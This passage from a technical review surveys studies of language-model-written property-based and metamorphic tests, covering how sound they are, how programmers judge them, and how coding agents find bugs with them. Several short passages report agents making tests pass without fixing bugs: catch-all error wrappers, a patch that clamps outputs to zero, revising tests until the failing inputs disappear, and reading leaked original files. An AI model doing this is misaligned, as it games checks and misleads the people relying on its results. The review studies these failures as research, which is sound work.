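The paper gives more direct evidence on soundness by comparing results before and after the checks were added. Before, 64.4% of programs passed and 25.3% returned wrong answers. Afterwards, the pass rate was unchanged, and wrong answers fell to 12.6% because the other programs now stopped with a failed check. The surviving checks seem to have rejected few correct programs, if any. They also missed about half of the programs that returned wrong answers, because the properties were too loose rather than false.

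### Properties that are almost true

In the earlier study *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Sunshine and Lemieux (2023) measured soundness directly. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries and asked for Hypothesis tests. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but the definitions and the kinds of mistake are still useful.

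Vikram and colleagues ran each test function 1,000 times on the real library. They called it valid if it raised no errors other than failed assertions, and sound if it raised no errors at all. This only approximates true soundness, and it relies on a failed assertion meaning that the property is false and not that the library has a bug, which is usually the case for widely used code. To test the measure, they labelled 219 assertions by hand. All but one of the tests that the measure classed as sound were also sound by their labels. The exception had a false assertion, but none of its runs produced the input that would make it fail.

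In the best configuration, GPT-4 listed up to five properties from the documentation and then wrote a separate test for each. Of its 733 test functions, 306 (41.74%) were both valid and sound, an average of 2.4 attempts per usable test. When GPT-4 wrote a single test for the whole function in one step, the rate was 25%. Across all models and both ways of asking, the rate was 26%.

Of GPT-4's 427 unusable tests in the best configuration, 333 crashed and 94 ran properly but contained a false assertion. In one that crashed, the generator drew time spans of unlimited length, and Python's date library raises an error when a span has too many days. Most of the visible errors were therefore in the code around the check rather than in the check itself, the opposite of the pattern in Nexus. Some of the crashing tests may also have contained false properties that the crash concealed. Still, this pattern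 helps automated use, because a system can detect a crash and request another test without needing the right answer.

False properties are harder to detect. In the hand-labelled sample, which came only from tests that ran, 79% of the assertions were sound. If each assertion in a test independently has a 79% chance of being sound, a test with three assertions has only about a 50% chance that all of them are.

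Many of the false properties held for most inputs. One test assumed that a network without a cycle has fewer connections than points. This is true if connections run both ways, but one-way connections from A to B, A to C and B to C make a network with three points, three connections and no cycle. Another test, for NumPy's running-total function, required the result to have the same shape as the input. According to the documentation, this holds only under certain conditions, and a table with one row and one column is a counterexample.

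A third test concerned the ISO calendar, which numbers the weeks of the year. GPT-4's test allowed for days at the end of December that belong to the next ISO year, but not for days at the start of January that belong to the previous one. For example, 1 January 2021 falls in week 53 of 2020. Such January days make up about 0.24% of all dates, so a test that drew 100 dates uniformly would reject a correct program about one time in five. A policy in training would then receive different rewards for the same correct program, and a short trial run of the test would probably not reveal why.

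A sound test can also be trivial, so Vikram and colleagues introduced a third measure, property coverage. They had GPT-4 extract five properties from each function's documentation, 200 in all. GPT-4 also wrote wrappers that call the real function and then change its output to violate one of the properties. For example, one wrapper reverses the list of running totals so they no longer increase. A property counts as covered if a valid and sound test fails on at least one of its wrappers. With five attempts per function, the best configuration covered 20.5% of the properties.

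### Whether programmers notice a false property

A person could perhaps catch a model's false properties by reviewing them before use, since a property is usually much shorter than the program it checks. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten HumanEval functions, assumed to be correct, each with an assertion about its result written by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. The programmers judged whether each assertion was correct, meaning sound.

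The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and just as high when they were wrong. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 to accept one. Years of experience, skill in Python and practice in writing assertions made no measurable difference.

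Natural-language comments explaining the assertions didn't improve people's accuracy either, even when they described the assertion exactly. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment.

These rates limit what review can achieve. Suppose 79% of a model's properties are sound, as in the hand-labelled sample from Vikram and colleagues, and reviewers judge them as these programmers did. The reviewers would discard a quarter of the sound properties and keep half of the unsound ones. About 85% of the remaining properties would be sound, a small improvement for two minutes of work per property. The assertions came from old models, and the functions are short and self-contained, but Kaufman and Murali expect people to do worse on more complex code.

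The function with the widest gap returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Of the programmers who saw its correct assertion, 92% judged it rightly. Only 10% did so for the incorrect one, which with clearer names reads:

```python
assert result == sorted([v for v in first
                         if v in second and result.count(v) == 1])
```

This assertion keeps the repeats in the first list, although it looks like a restatement of the task. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the correct result is `[1]`, but the assertion passes only if the result is `[1, 1]`.

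The filter in PGS would not catch this mistake using the two examples in the function's description. Neither has a repeated element in its first list, so the false assertion holds for both correct results. One more trusted example, with a repeat in that list, would refute it. People with limited time to check a model's properties may do better to work out the correct result for a few awkward inputs than to read the properties.

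## What do properties catch in generated code that examples miss?

A property is worth adding to a set of examples only if it rejects wrong programs that the examples accept. Such programs should be common in generated code. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) report in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* that generated code frequently looks correct on typical inputs but fails on edge cases and invalid inputs, which a short list of examples can easily leave out.

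### Programs that pass every unit test

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues took programs that had passed a benchmark's unit tests (example-based tests of a single function) and ran them against property-based tests written by a language model. They call this method X-PBT. GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the programs to solve problems from HumanEval and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a property.

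More examples still missed some property failures. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed a held-out test suite failed a property.

A wrong program can sometimes pass both suites because the suites themselves contain errors. Holloway and colleagues audited the property failures by hand and found that 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. Benchmark builders commonly get their expected outputs by running the reference solution, which makes any bug in it part of the tests. A program with the same bug then passes, and a correct program fails.

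The other 74% of the failures could be either bugs in the generated program alone or false alarms, so the 2.8% to 15.3% is an upper limit on the share of passing programs that the properties showed to be wrong. The audit also gives a rough lower limit, because a program that fails a sound property is wrong even if the reference solution fails it too. If the 26% held for every model and benchmark, at least 0.7% to 4.0% of passing programs had a real bug.

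*From Prompts to Properties* (Bose, 2025) is an older and less conclusive study. It tested StarCoder and CodeLlama, two open code models from 2023, on 100 problems each from MBPP and HumanEval. Depending on the model and benchmark, 43% to 52% of the programs satisfied all of a problem's properties, 29% to 32% satisfied some, and 18% to 23% failed outright. Bose concluded that unit tests overestimate correctness, partly because 52% of StarCoder's MBPP programs satisfied all the properties, while its chance of passing the unit tests at least once in ten attempts was 58.8%. The fairer comparison is with its chance of passing in a single attempt, which was 49.1%. By that comparison, StarCoder did slightly better on properties than on unit tests on both benchmarks, and CodeLlama did worse. Overall rates also can't show whether the same program passed the unit tests and failed the properties, which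 is what X-PBT measures.

### Does it matter which model writes the properties?

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examines the assumption, which developers tend to make, that tests are an independent check even when the same model wrote the program. If the program and tests share a misreading of the task, the wrong program passes and the measured failure rate is too low. The bias could also make the rate too high. Suppose a task doesn't specify what to return for an empty list. A model that always returns `None` in its own code may write a property that requires `None`, and this would reject other models' programs that make a different but equally good choice.

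Holloway and colleagues checked for self-bias with a round-robin, in which the models take turns writing the properties. Three models give nine pairings of a program writer with a property writer, and in three of these a model tests its own code. If self-bias explained the results, those three would stand out from the other six. They report that self-bias did not explain the failure rates.

A round-robin cannot detect a mistake that all the models share. If an ambiguous description leads every model to the same false property, correct programs fail in all nine pairings and the failure rates still agree. Agreement between the rates makes it unlikely that the failures came from how models treat their own code, but it doesn't show how many were false alarms.

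### Sixteen functions with known bugs

In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) compared property-based and example-based tests on known bugs. They ran HumanEval's 164 reference solutions against HumanEval+, an extended version with about 80 times as many tests, and 21 of the solutions failed, which makes the reference bugs in the X-PBT audit less surprising. They dropped five of the 21 because the task descriptions were ambiguous and kept 16 with bugs at boundary values, on large inputs or on unusual input structures. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote both kinds of tests for each function.

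In the study, the same model wrote both kinds of test for the same functions, and its property-based tests were faulty about half as often as its example-based tests. Before measuring detection, the researchers removed 7 of 146 property-based tests (4.8%) and 48 of 468 example-based tests (10.3%) as faulty. Two of the seven faulty property-based tests had coding errors, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, and the other five had errors of logic.

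The gap per function is wider, partly because the model wrote three times as many examples. Twelve of the 16 functions had at least one faulty example, and 5 had at least one faulty property. Under an all-or-nothing reward, any of these faulty tests could have failed a correct program. The 5 functions with faulty properties are 31% of the total, twice the highest failure rate in X-PBT, so false alarms from unfiltered properties could in principle produce X-PBT's highest rate without any bugs.

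With the faulty tests removed, each style found 11 of the 16 bugs. Both styles found nine of the same bugs, so together they found 13, or 81%. A test counted as finding a bug if an assertion failed or the function ran for more than 15 seconds. The table covers the seven bugs that at least one style missed.

| Function | Bug | Properties | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | Too slow for large $n$ | Found | Missed; largest $n$ was 35 |
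| Whether a dictionary's keys are all in the same case | Ignores keys after the second | Found | Missed; too little variety |
| Replacing spaces with underscores | Turns two trailing spaces into one underscore | Missed; never drew such a string | Found |
| Returning $x$ if $n$ is prime, otherwise $y$ | Returns $x$ whenever $n \le 0$ | Missed; drew only $n \ge 1$ | Found |
| Remainder of $2^n$ divided by $p$ | Wrong for $n=0$, $p=1$ | Missed | Missed |
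| Two functions on integers | Imprecise or too slow for very large numbers | Missed; largest was 1,000 | Missed; largest was 1,024 |

By the researchers' account, each miss happened because no test tried a revealing input. The Fibonacci bug shows how little the rule itself can contribute. With clearer names, one of the model's tests reads:

```python
@given(integers(min_value=0, max_value=100))
def test_fibonacci(n):
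    assert fibonacci(n) >= 0
```

A function that always returned 7 would pass this test. The property-based tests found the bug because their generator drew values of $n$ up to 100, for which the function took too long. By contrast, no generator drew the input that exposes the remainder bug. The reference solution returns 1 as the remainder when $2^0$ is divided by 1, but the correct remainder is 0. A simple check that the remainder is smaller than the divisor would have caught the error on that input.

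The examples did better when a model could guess which values might cause trouble. For the prime-number function, the model wrote examples for 0, -1 and -7, but in its properties it restricted every generator to positive numbers, so they could not have revealed the bug however many inputs they drew. Generators were better at finding bugs that required a large input or one with a shape nobody thought to write down, such as a dictionary whose first two keys are lowercase and whose third is uppercase.

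Sixteen functions are too few to rank the styles. Each style caught two bugs that the other missed, and a statistical test found no difference. The selection also favours examples in one respect, because the bugs were identified by failing HumanEval+, itself a large collection of inputs with expected outputs. The sample therefore contains no bugs that only a property can find. People, not models, wrote these faulty functions, so their mix of bugs may differ from the mix in generated code.

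### Human-written tests in 40 projects

Ravi and Coblenz made a much larger comparison, using tests that people wrote. They planted faults in 40 Python projects, producing faulty copies known as mutants. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports that unit tests and property-based tests together detected 1,610 mutants. Unit tests detected 1,365 and property-based tests 467. These add up to 1,832, so both kinds must have detected 222 of the same mutants.

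| Detected by | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests only | 1,143 | 71.0% |
| Property-based tests only | 245 | 15.2% |
| Both | 222 | 13.8% |

Canedo puts the share of mutants that both kinds of test detected at about 15%, close to the 13.8% calculated from the totals. Unit tests detected more mutants than property-based tests in 32 projects, fewer in 6, and the same number in 2. Yet Ravi and Coblenz also found that the average property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test.

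The two results are compatible because the projects had far more unit tests. If the factor of 50 comes from dividing each total by the number of tests, there were nearly 150 unit tests for every property-based test. In a made-up project, 100 functions have four mutants each. The developers write one property-based test for each of ten functions, and these detect all 40 mutants there, or 4 per test. They also write five unit tests for every function, and these 500 tests detect 300 mutants, or 0.6 per test. The average property-based test detects almost seven times as many mutants as the average unit test, but the unit tests detect over seven times as many in total because they also cover the 90 functions without a property-based test.

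A single property-based test can detect so many mutants because it runs the function on many inputs. *Teralizer* (2025), a paper on turning unit tests into property-based ones, gives the example of an absolute-value function. The correct version returns $x$ if $x \ge 0$ and $-x$ otherwise. A mutant changes the condition to $x = 0$, so it turns 5 into -5. A unit test that only checks that 0 returns 0 still passes, but a property-based test fails as soon as it draws a positive number. A second unit test with the input 5 would also detect the mutant. Counting detected mutants per test therefore compares one input with 100 or so, and it ignores how long each test takes to write and run. In the study by Tanaka and colleagues, the property-based tests took 2.5 seconds on average and the example-based ones 1.0.

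That study also suggests how the two kinds of test compare when they cover the same functions. After the faulty tests were removed, 139 property-based tests found as many bugs as 420 example-based ones, so each property-based test was about three times as effective on average. That advantage is much smaller than the factor of 50, and unit tests no longer lead overall, as one would expect if their lead in the 40 projects came mostly from covering more code.

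But coverage can't be the whole explanation. Canedo wrote 12 sets of property-based tests for an air traffic control simulator that already had example-based tests, and ran both on 366 mutants in four modules. The property-based tests were 6 to 33 times as efficient per test, but they detected only 3 mutants that the examples missed, while the examples detected 64 that the properties missed. Canedo attributes part of the shortfall to tests that used the faulty code to calculate their expected values. One person wrote both suites for a single system, so the results may not apply to other projects.

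A property can also miss a bug because it doesn't check the behavior that is wrong, as happened with a bug that led Canedo to write those tests. In the simulator, an aircraft was supposed to circle a fixed point but flew a stable loop of the right shape 8.5 nautical miles away. The example-based tests passed, and so did an earlier set of property-based tests, which checked the order in which the aircraft flew the parts of the loop but not its position. More inputs would not have helped there, and they would probably have added little in the 40 projects either. When Ravi and Coblenz varied the number of inputs, 96% of the mutants they found appeared within the first 350 inputs.

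### Substitutes or complements?

Neither properties nor examples could replace the other in the 40 projects. The properties missed 1,143 of the 1,365 mutants that the unit tests detected, and the unit tests missed 245 of the 467 mutants that the properties detected. Properties come closest to being redundant in the simulator, where they add little to what the examples find. The repair experiments by He and colleagues also suggest that properties don't fully replace examples, since feedback from properties helped repair many programs, but correct hidden examples helped repair more.

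The case for using both properties and examples is therefore strong, provided that the examples have correct expected outputs. Without them, examples may add nothing. In an experiment described in *PROGRESS* (2026), tests from EvoSuite, an automatic test generator, detected none of 562 bugs planted in Java methods. Such regression tests record what the current code returns, even when it is wrong. Properties that a pipeline had derived from the intended behaviour could still expose bugs, and 93% of these properties held on the original code. The EvoSuite result is only weak evidence about examples whose expected outputs come from a correct source.

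A reward that requires a program to pass both the example suite and the property suite catches every bug that either suite catches, but it also rejects a correct program whenever either suite does. In the study by Tanaka and colleagues, an unfiltered combined suite would have had a faulty test for at least 12 of the 16 functions.

But the two styles can also check each other before anyone uses them to grade a program. A property can be tested on an example's input and expected output without running any program. The faulty quicksort test lists `[1, 2, 3]` as the expected output for `[3, 1, 3, 2]`. This pair breaks the rule that sorting keeps every element, because one 3 is missing. Either the example or the property is therefore wrong, and a person has only one short list to examine.

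## How well do coding agents find real bugs with property tests?

Many of the tests discussed so far came from models that never ran them. A coding agent is a model that can run commands and edit files, so it can read a library's source code, run its own tests and revise them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used a coding agent to look for unknown bugs in published Python code.

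### An agent that reports bugs

Their agent, Agentic-PBT, is a long prompt for Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked. The prompt sets out six steps:

1. Determine whether the target is a module, a file or a single function.
2. Read its documentation and source code.
3. Propose properties that the code claims to have, in its documentation or comments or through the way other code uses it.
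4. Write these properties as Hypothesis tests.
5. Run the tests and judge each result.
6. Report each failure that looks like a real bug, with the test, the shrunk input, a short script that reproduces the failure and, if possible, a patch.

The fifth step is the main advance on Proptest-AI, the current name for Vikram and colleagues' prompts, which left users to sort out failed tests. The agent considers whether each failure happens every time, whether real callers could pass such an input, whether the code is supposed to satisfy the property and whether users would be affected. If it decides a failure is a false alarm, it revises the test and runs it again. The agent also has to check that a passing test actually tests something. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later article on the project by Maaz and colleagues, describes a test that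 passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that catches every error. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test exposed a bug.

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. They picked 30 packages by hand, half from the standard library, and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

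One report concerned NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. Its function `wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. Slightly simplified, the agent's test reads:

```python
@given(floats(min_value=1e8, max_value=1e15),
       floats(min_value=0.1, max_value=10.0))
def test_wald(mean, scale):
    draws = numpy.random.wald(mean, scale, size=1000)
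    assert min(draws) >= 0
```

The test failed at a mean of 100 million, where some samples were negative. Maaz and colleagues traced the error to catastrophic cancellation, in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves a small difference that is mostly rounding error. The error was large enough to violate even this very loose property.

The agent suggested several possible fixes in its report and sketched code that replaced each negative sample with zero. That patch would have passed the test without making the calculation more accurate. Maaz and colleagues instead rewrote the formula, which reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy's maintainers merged the change.

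### How many reports were right

To estimate how many of the 984 reports were right, Maaz and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 score them all to set aside clear false alarms, then drew 50 at random from the top-scoring 80%. Two researchers judged each report separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They concluded that 28 of the 50 (56%) described real bugs and that 16 of these were worth reporting to the maintainers. Their agreement before discussion was low (a kappa of 0.31), so it was often unclear whether a report described a bug.

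The 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from 42% to 70% and applies only to the top 80% of reports. The researchers' estimate of $9.93 per real bug assumes the 56% holds for all 984 reports. If none of the reports in the bottom fifth were real, the cost would be about $12.40 per real bug. The later article describes the 50 reports as "manually selected" rather than randomly sampled. If so, the 56% can't be extended to any of the other reports.

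A second scoring scheme, based on lessons from the first review, identified real bugs more reliably. Of the 21 reports that received full marks, 18 described real bugs. Checking reports still takes far more effort than producing them. In a later phase of the project, three paid experts reviewed the most serious reports, averaging one hour per bug.

The researchers sent five reports to maintainers, who merged patches for three of them, including the one for NumPy. Another report described a function that should split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk every time. The agent found this bug by joining the chunks and comparing the result with the original dictionary.

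The maintainers of the date library dateutil rejected the report they received about its Easter function. The property tested was that Easter falls on a Sunday in March or April, and the report listed two dates for 2480 as errors. The function returned Friday 19 April with its option for the old Julian calendar and Sunday 5 May with its option for Orthodox Easter. But 19 April in the Julian calendar is 5 May in the modern one, so both dates were the same Sunday, and Orthodox Easter often falls in May. The test in the report also could not have failed as written, because it catches every error, including its own failed assertions. The agent's review of its own tests evidently missed this.

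The 56% is the agent's precision, the share of its reports that were right. Its recall, the share of existing bugs it found, is unknown because nobody knows how many bugs the 100 packages contain. A module with no reports may have had no bugs, or the agent may have missed them.

### Recall on planted bugs

Jing and colleagues measured recall by planting 365 bugs in PBT-Bench, a benchmark of 100 problems based on 40 real Python libraries. A language model proposed the bugs, and people reviewed them. Each bug violates the library's documentation, but the existing tests miss it, and it is at least two calls below the functions that users call directly. The agent gets the library, its documentation and the existing tests, but no description of the bugs. Jing and colleagues removed or redesigned any problem that both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 solved completely in one attempt, so the remaining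 bugs are harder than average.

The benchmark scores an agent's tests by running each one on the library with all of the problem's bugs in place, then removing one bug and running the test again. A bug counts as found if at least one test fails while the bug is present and passes once it is gone. Tests of false properties fail both times and are ignored, so they don't lower the agent's score as they would under an all-or-nothing reward. But the scoring can miss bugs when a broad property exposes two at once, because the test still fails when only one is removed.

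The agents worked under two prompts. The open prompt asked for a test that fails on the current library but would pass once the problem was fixed. The property prompt required Hypothesis, asked for at least five tests based on the documentation and listed kinds of property to look for. No agent used Hypothesis under the open prompt, so those tests were all example-based. The table shows each model's recall, averaged over problems and repeated runs.

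| Model | Property prompt | Open prompt | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.4% | 76.7% | +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 39.3% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 78.0% | 53.5% | +24.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.1% | 66.6% | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8% | 56.2% | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.0% | 64.2% | -3.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 58.1% | 37.8% | +20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.3% | 31.4% | +22.9 |
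| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.1% | 50.1% | -8.0 |

Jing and colleagues selected bugs that suit property-based tests, but Grok 4.1 Fast still found more of them with example-based tests. DeepSeek V3.2 did too, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most from the property prompt, mainly because under the open prompt it typically wrote two tests per problem and stopped after exposing one bug, even though that prompt mentioned there might be more. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. Jing and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt that told the agent to use Hypothesis and cover the documentation but did not list kinds of property. Opus 4.8 did as well with this as with the full prompt, so it could already choose suitable properties without the list and probably just needed an instruction to be thorough. The full prompt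 added another 7 points for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 11 for DeepSeek V3.2. Jing and colleagues suggest training models with a reward for exposing every violation instead of just one.

The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. The easiest bugs require at most one condition on the input, the middle ones require several at once, and the hardest involve several calls to the library. The first eight models tested (all but Opus 4.8) found 66%, 60% and 51% of the bugs at these levels, averaged over both prompts. With the property prompt, Opus 4.8 found 88%, 83% and 76%.

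No single pairing of those eight models and two prompts found all the bugs. The best one found 86.8% of them in at least two of its three runs, and all 16 together found 99.5%, missing two bugs. One is in bidict, a library for two-way dictionaries, where updating a dictionary from another two-way dictionary replaces the existing contents instead of adding to them. About 70% of random inputs expose the bug once a test makes that call, but agents rarely made it. The other bug affects configuration files that split one table into at least three sections with other tables in between, and generators rarely produced such files.

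Jing and colleagues also used automatic rules to classify a sample of 320 failures to find a bug. Under the open prompt, 59% of the failures involved an incorrect assertion, usually a wrong expected output, compared with 21% under the property prompt. This supports the idea that properties are easier to get right than expected outputs, but only indirectly, because the percentages are of failures rather than all tests.

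Most failures under the property prompt instead came from the test inputs. In 31% of all failures under this prompt, the generator's range excluded the values that trigger the bug, and in another 31% the test discarded those values as if they were invalid. For instance, one bug appeared only when two values were equal, but its test skipped every input where they were equal.

The property prompt told agents to run each test on 200 inputs. Hypothesis runs 100 by default, as an example in its *Configuring test settings* shows, although Jing and colleagues describe 200 as the default. Their recall figures are still correct for 200 inputs, but the same tests would probably find fewer bugs at the default setting. By the sampling formula, if one input in 100 exposes a bug, a test has an 87% chance of finding it with 200 inputs and a 63% chance with 100.

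An early version of the benchmark had a more serious flaw. It sometimes left backup copies of the original files where agents could find them, and agents read them in 383 of 4,800 runs. The researchers repeated the affected runs and detected no effect on recall. But an agent that can see the original code can compare it with the faulty version instead of working out a property, so a training system would need to prevent such leaks.

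### Databases, compilers and other programs

Both studies tested Python libraries, which a test can call directly. Naziri and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT on ten programs from five fields, using Claude Opus 5 and changing only 32 of the prompt's 290 lines. Six of the programs take text written in a specific language, such as database queries, scheduling files or C programs. For each of these, the researchers wrote a short piece of code that runs the program and returns its output. The agent wrote the generators and properties.

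Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports with the programs' developers. Of these, 44 were duplicates, meaning someone else had independently reported the same bug. They counted a duplicate only if its first public report came after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned about the bug from that report. Of the other 136 reports, developers confirmed 65 and had fixed 23 of those bugs.

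| Field (programs) | Reports | New, confirmed | Duplicates | Pending | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (JAX, PyTorch) | 50 | 30 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| Serving language models (vLLM, SGLang) | 66 | 8 | 36 | 21 | 1 |
| Databases (PostgreSQL, ArangoDB) | 32 | 5 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| System software (OpenSSH, cronie) | 18 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Compilers (GCC, Clang) | 14 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 180 | 65 | 44 | 68 | 3 |

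Developers rejected only three reports, but the researchers had screened every report before filing it. Another AI agent discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining bug themselves. In a separate experiment, they examined 30 unscreened failures from the agent's finished tests, and only 9 (30%) were real bugs. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Even after an agent has revised its tests, most of their failures may be false alarms.

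Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The rest were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it includes a way to check whether the answer is right. For example, an ArangoDB function that replaces text within a string returned a null value when the string was empty. The agent's test caught this by comparing the function with its Python equivalent. ArangoDB's developers merged a fix the day after they confirmed the bug.

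In a sample of 500 of the agent's tests, 78% checked a property from the documentation and 14% checked one from the code. For the two programs that serve language models, the shares were 56% and 38%.

The share of tests that checked a condition on a single outcome ranged from 40% for databases to 72% for software that serves language models. Tests of the deep learning libraries often compared results with another library, such as NumPy. Tests of system software often compared two settings that the manual describes as equivalent, for example `@weekly` and `0 0 * * 0`, which both schedule a job for midnight on Sunday.

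Naziri and colleagues also compared the agent's tests with fuzzers, which generate large numbers of inputs and mostly look for crashes. In 12 hours on the two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and Agentic-PBT found 4, with none in common. The agent's tests reached 73% to 79% as many branches (alternative paths through the compilers' code) as MetaMut did. This comparison favours MetaMut, because the agent's tests covered only 30 features of each compiler. On PyTorch, where every tool tested the same 50 functions, Agentic-PBT reached more branches than either of the two fuzzers. Fuzzers are good at producing inputs but mostly can't detect wrong results, so Naziri and colleagues suggest using them to check properties that a model extracts from the documentation.

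Some documented properties are hard to check because the program's output doesn't show the relevant behaviour. For example, the scheduler cronie reads files that contain both jobs and settings, but its output doesn't show whether it read a line as a job or a setting. Because cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, the agent wrote a file with 1,000 settings followed by the line in question. Cronie reports an error if it reads that line as another setting, and accepts the file if it reads the line as a job. This test requires knowing about the limit, which isn't part of the property. With newly generated code, the author of the task can avoid the problem by requiring the program to output the information the test needs.

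### What carries over to newly generated code

All of these studies tested established programs that had documentation and users and mostly worked, rather than code that a model had just written.

The lack of documentation is probably the biggest obstacle. For a new program, the closest substitute is the task description, which usually contains fewer rules. Comments that a model writes alongside its code are less useful, because if the model got the task wrong, they will probably describe the program it wrote instead of the one it should have written. The agent can still look for inconsistencies within the code, but that won't reveal a mistake made consistently throughout the program.

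New code also has no history of use, which the agent relies on to judge failures. The agent can't check how other code calls a function if nothing calls it yet. There are no maintainers to explain that an odd result is intentional, as dateutil's did, so whoever wrote the task has to decide whether the result is a bug.

On the other hand, a failed test is more likely to indicate a real bug in new code, because new code has more bugs. Suppose that 5% of properties fail because they are faulty, close to the share that Tanaka and colleagues found. If 2% of the functions in an established library have a bug that their property exposes, only about 29% of the failures involve a real bug. If 20% of newly generated functions have such a bug, about 83% of the failures do, even with tests of the same quality. The 2% and 20% are invented, but the share would be higher for new code whenever new code has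 more of these bugs.

Letting the agent revise its tests is also riskier when the code has more bugs. When a test fails on an established library, the library is usually right, so it makes sense to suspect the test. In new code, suspecting the test can lead the agent to change a correct test until it passes despite the bug. Something similar happened in the study by Naziri and colleagues. The agent found and reported a failure in PyTorch's `torch.fft.ifftshift`, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure, so the test alone would have missed the bug. The researchers recommend that agents record which inputs they exclude.

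With Opus 5, the agent cost about $2.20 for each feature it tested, which is too much to spend on every program that a policy writes during training if the tests are to provide a reward. It would be much cheaper to have the agent write the properties once per task, from the task description, and run them on every attempt. The agent then couldn't adapt its tests to a particular faulty program or use a working program to discover that one of its properties was false.

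## Can models find valid metamorphic relations?

A metamorphic relation that a model writes from a task description must be true of the task and runnable as a test, and it should fail on many wrong programs. Zheng and colleagues describe finding relations and building the changed inputs by hand as a long-standing obstacle to metamorphic testing, one that language models might ease.

### A true relation and a false one

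Multiplying the length of every road in a network by a positive number $k$ also multiplies the shortest distance between two towns by $k$. Every route grows by the same factor, so the shortest one stays the shortest. In Hypothesis, the test might read:

```python
@given(road_networks(), integers(min_value=2, max_value=1000))
def test_scaling(network, k):
    scaled = {road: k * length for road, length in network.items()}
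    assert distance(scaled, "A", "C") == k * distance(network, "A", "C")
```

Someone still has to write `road_networks`, a generator of connected networks. It should use whole-number lengths, since rounding errors in decimals could cause false alarms.

The earlier network has roads from A to B (2 km), B to C (3 km) and A to C (10 km). A program that counts roads instead of adding their lengths returns 1 for the trip from A to C, and still returns 1 after every length triples, so it fails the scaling test, though it passes the test that compares the two directions of travel. But a program that always takes the direct road returns 10 km and then 30 km, so it passes the scaling test even though the shortest route is 5 km.

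A model might also propose that adding the same length to every road leaves the shortest route unchanged. This is false because a route with more roads gains more length, but it sounds just as reasonable.

| Added to every road | Route through B | Direct road | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 5 km | 10 km | Through B |
| 4 km | 13 km | 14 km | Through B |
| 6 km | 17 km | 16 km | Direct |

In this network, the relation holds for any addition below 5 km, so a trial run with small additions would not reveal the mistake. A correct relation has to allow for the number of roads. Let $d$ be the shortest distance between two different towns, $m$ the number of roads on a shortest route, and $d'$ the shortest distance after adding $c > 0$ to every road. Then

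$$d + c \;\le\; d' \;\le\; d + mc.$$

The lower limit holds because every route uses at least one road, and the upper limit holds because the old route is still available. For $c = 6$, the new distance is 16 km, which lies between the limits of 11 and 17 km.

Published relations can have the same flaw. *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) explains metamorphic testing with the example that a navigation app's route should get shorter if the destination moves closer to the start. That fails if the new destination is across a river with no bridge nearby. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of tools for detecting defects in code, which found that many publicly shared transformations meant to preserve a program's behaviour actually change it.

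### From requirements to executable relations

Shin, Pastore and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to automate the whole process in *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*. They gave ChatGPT a requirements document, asked it to pick out sentences about inputs and outputs, and then had it rewrite these as relations. Asking for relations in a single step had produced nothing useful. In a separate conversation, they gave ChatGPT three worked examples and a description of the functions it could call, then had it turn the relations into code.

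One relation, for an online shop, was that adding a filter to a search should reduce the number of results or make them match the filter more closely. Taken literally, this fails when every result already matches the filter, because the results don't change. The correct version is that adding a filter must not increase the number of results.

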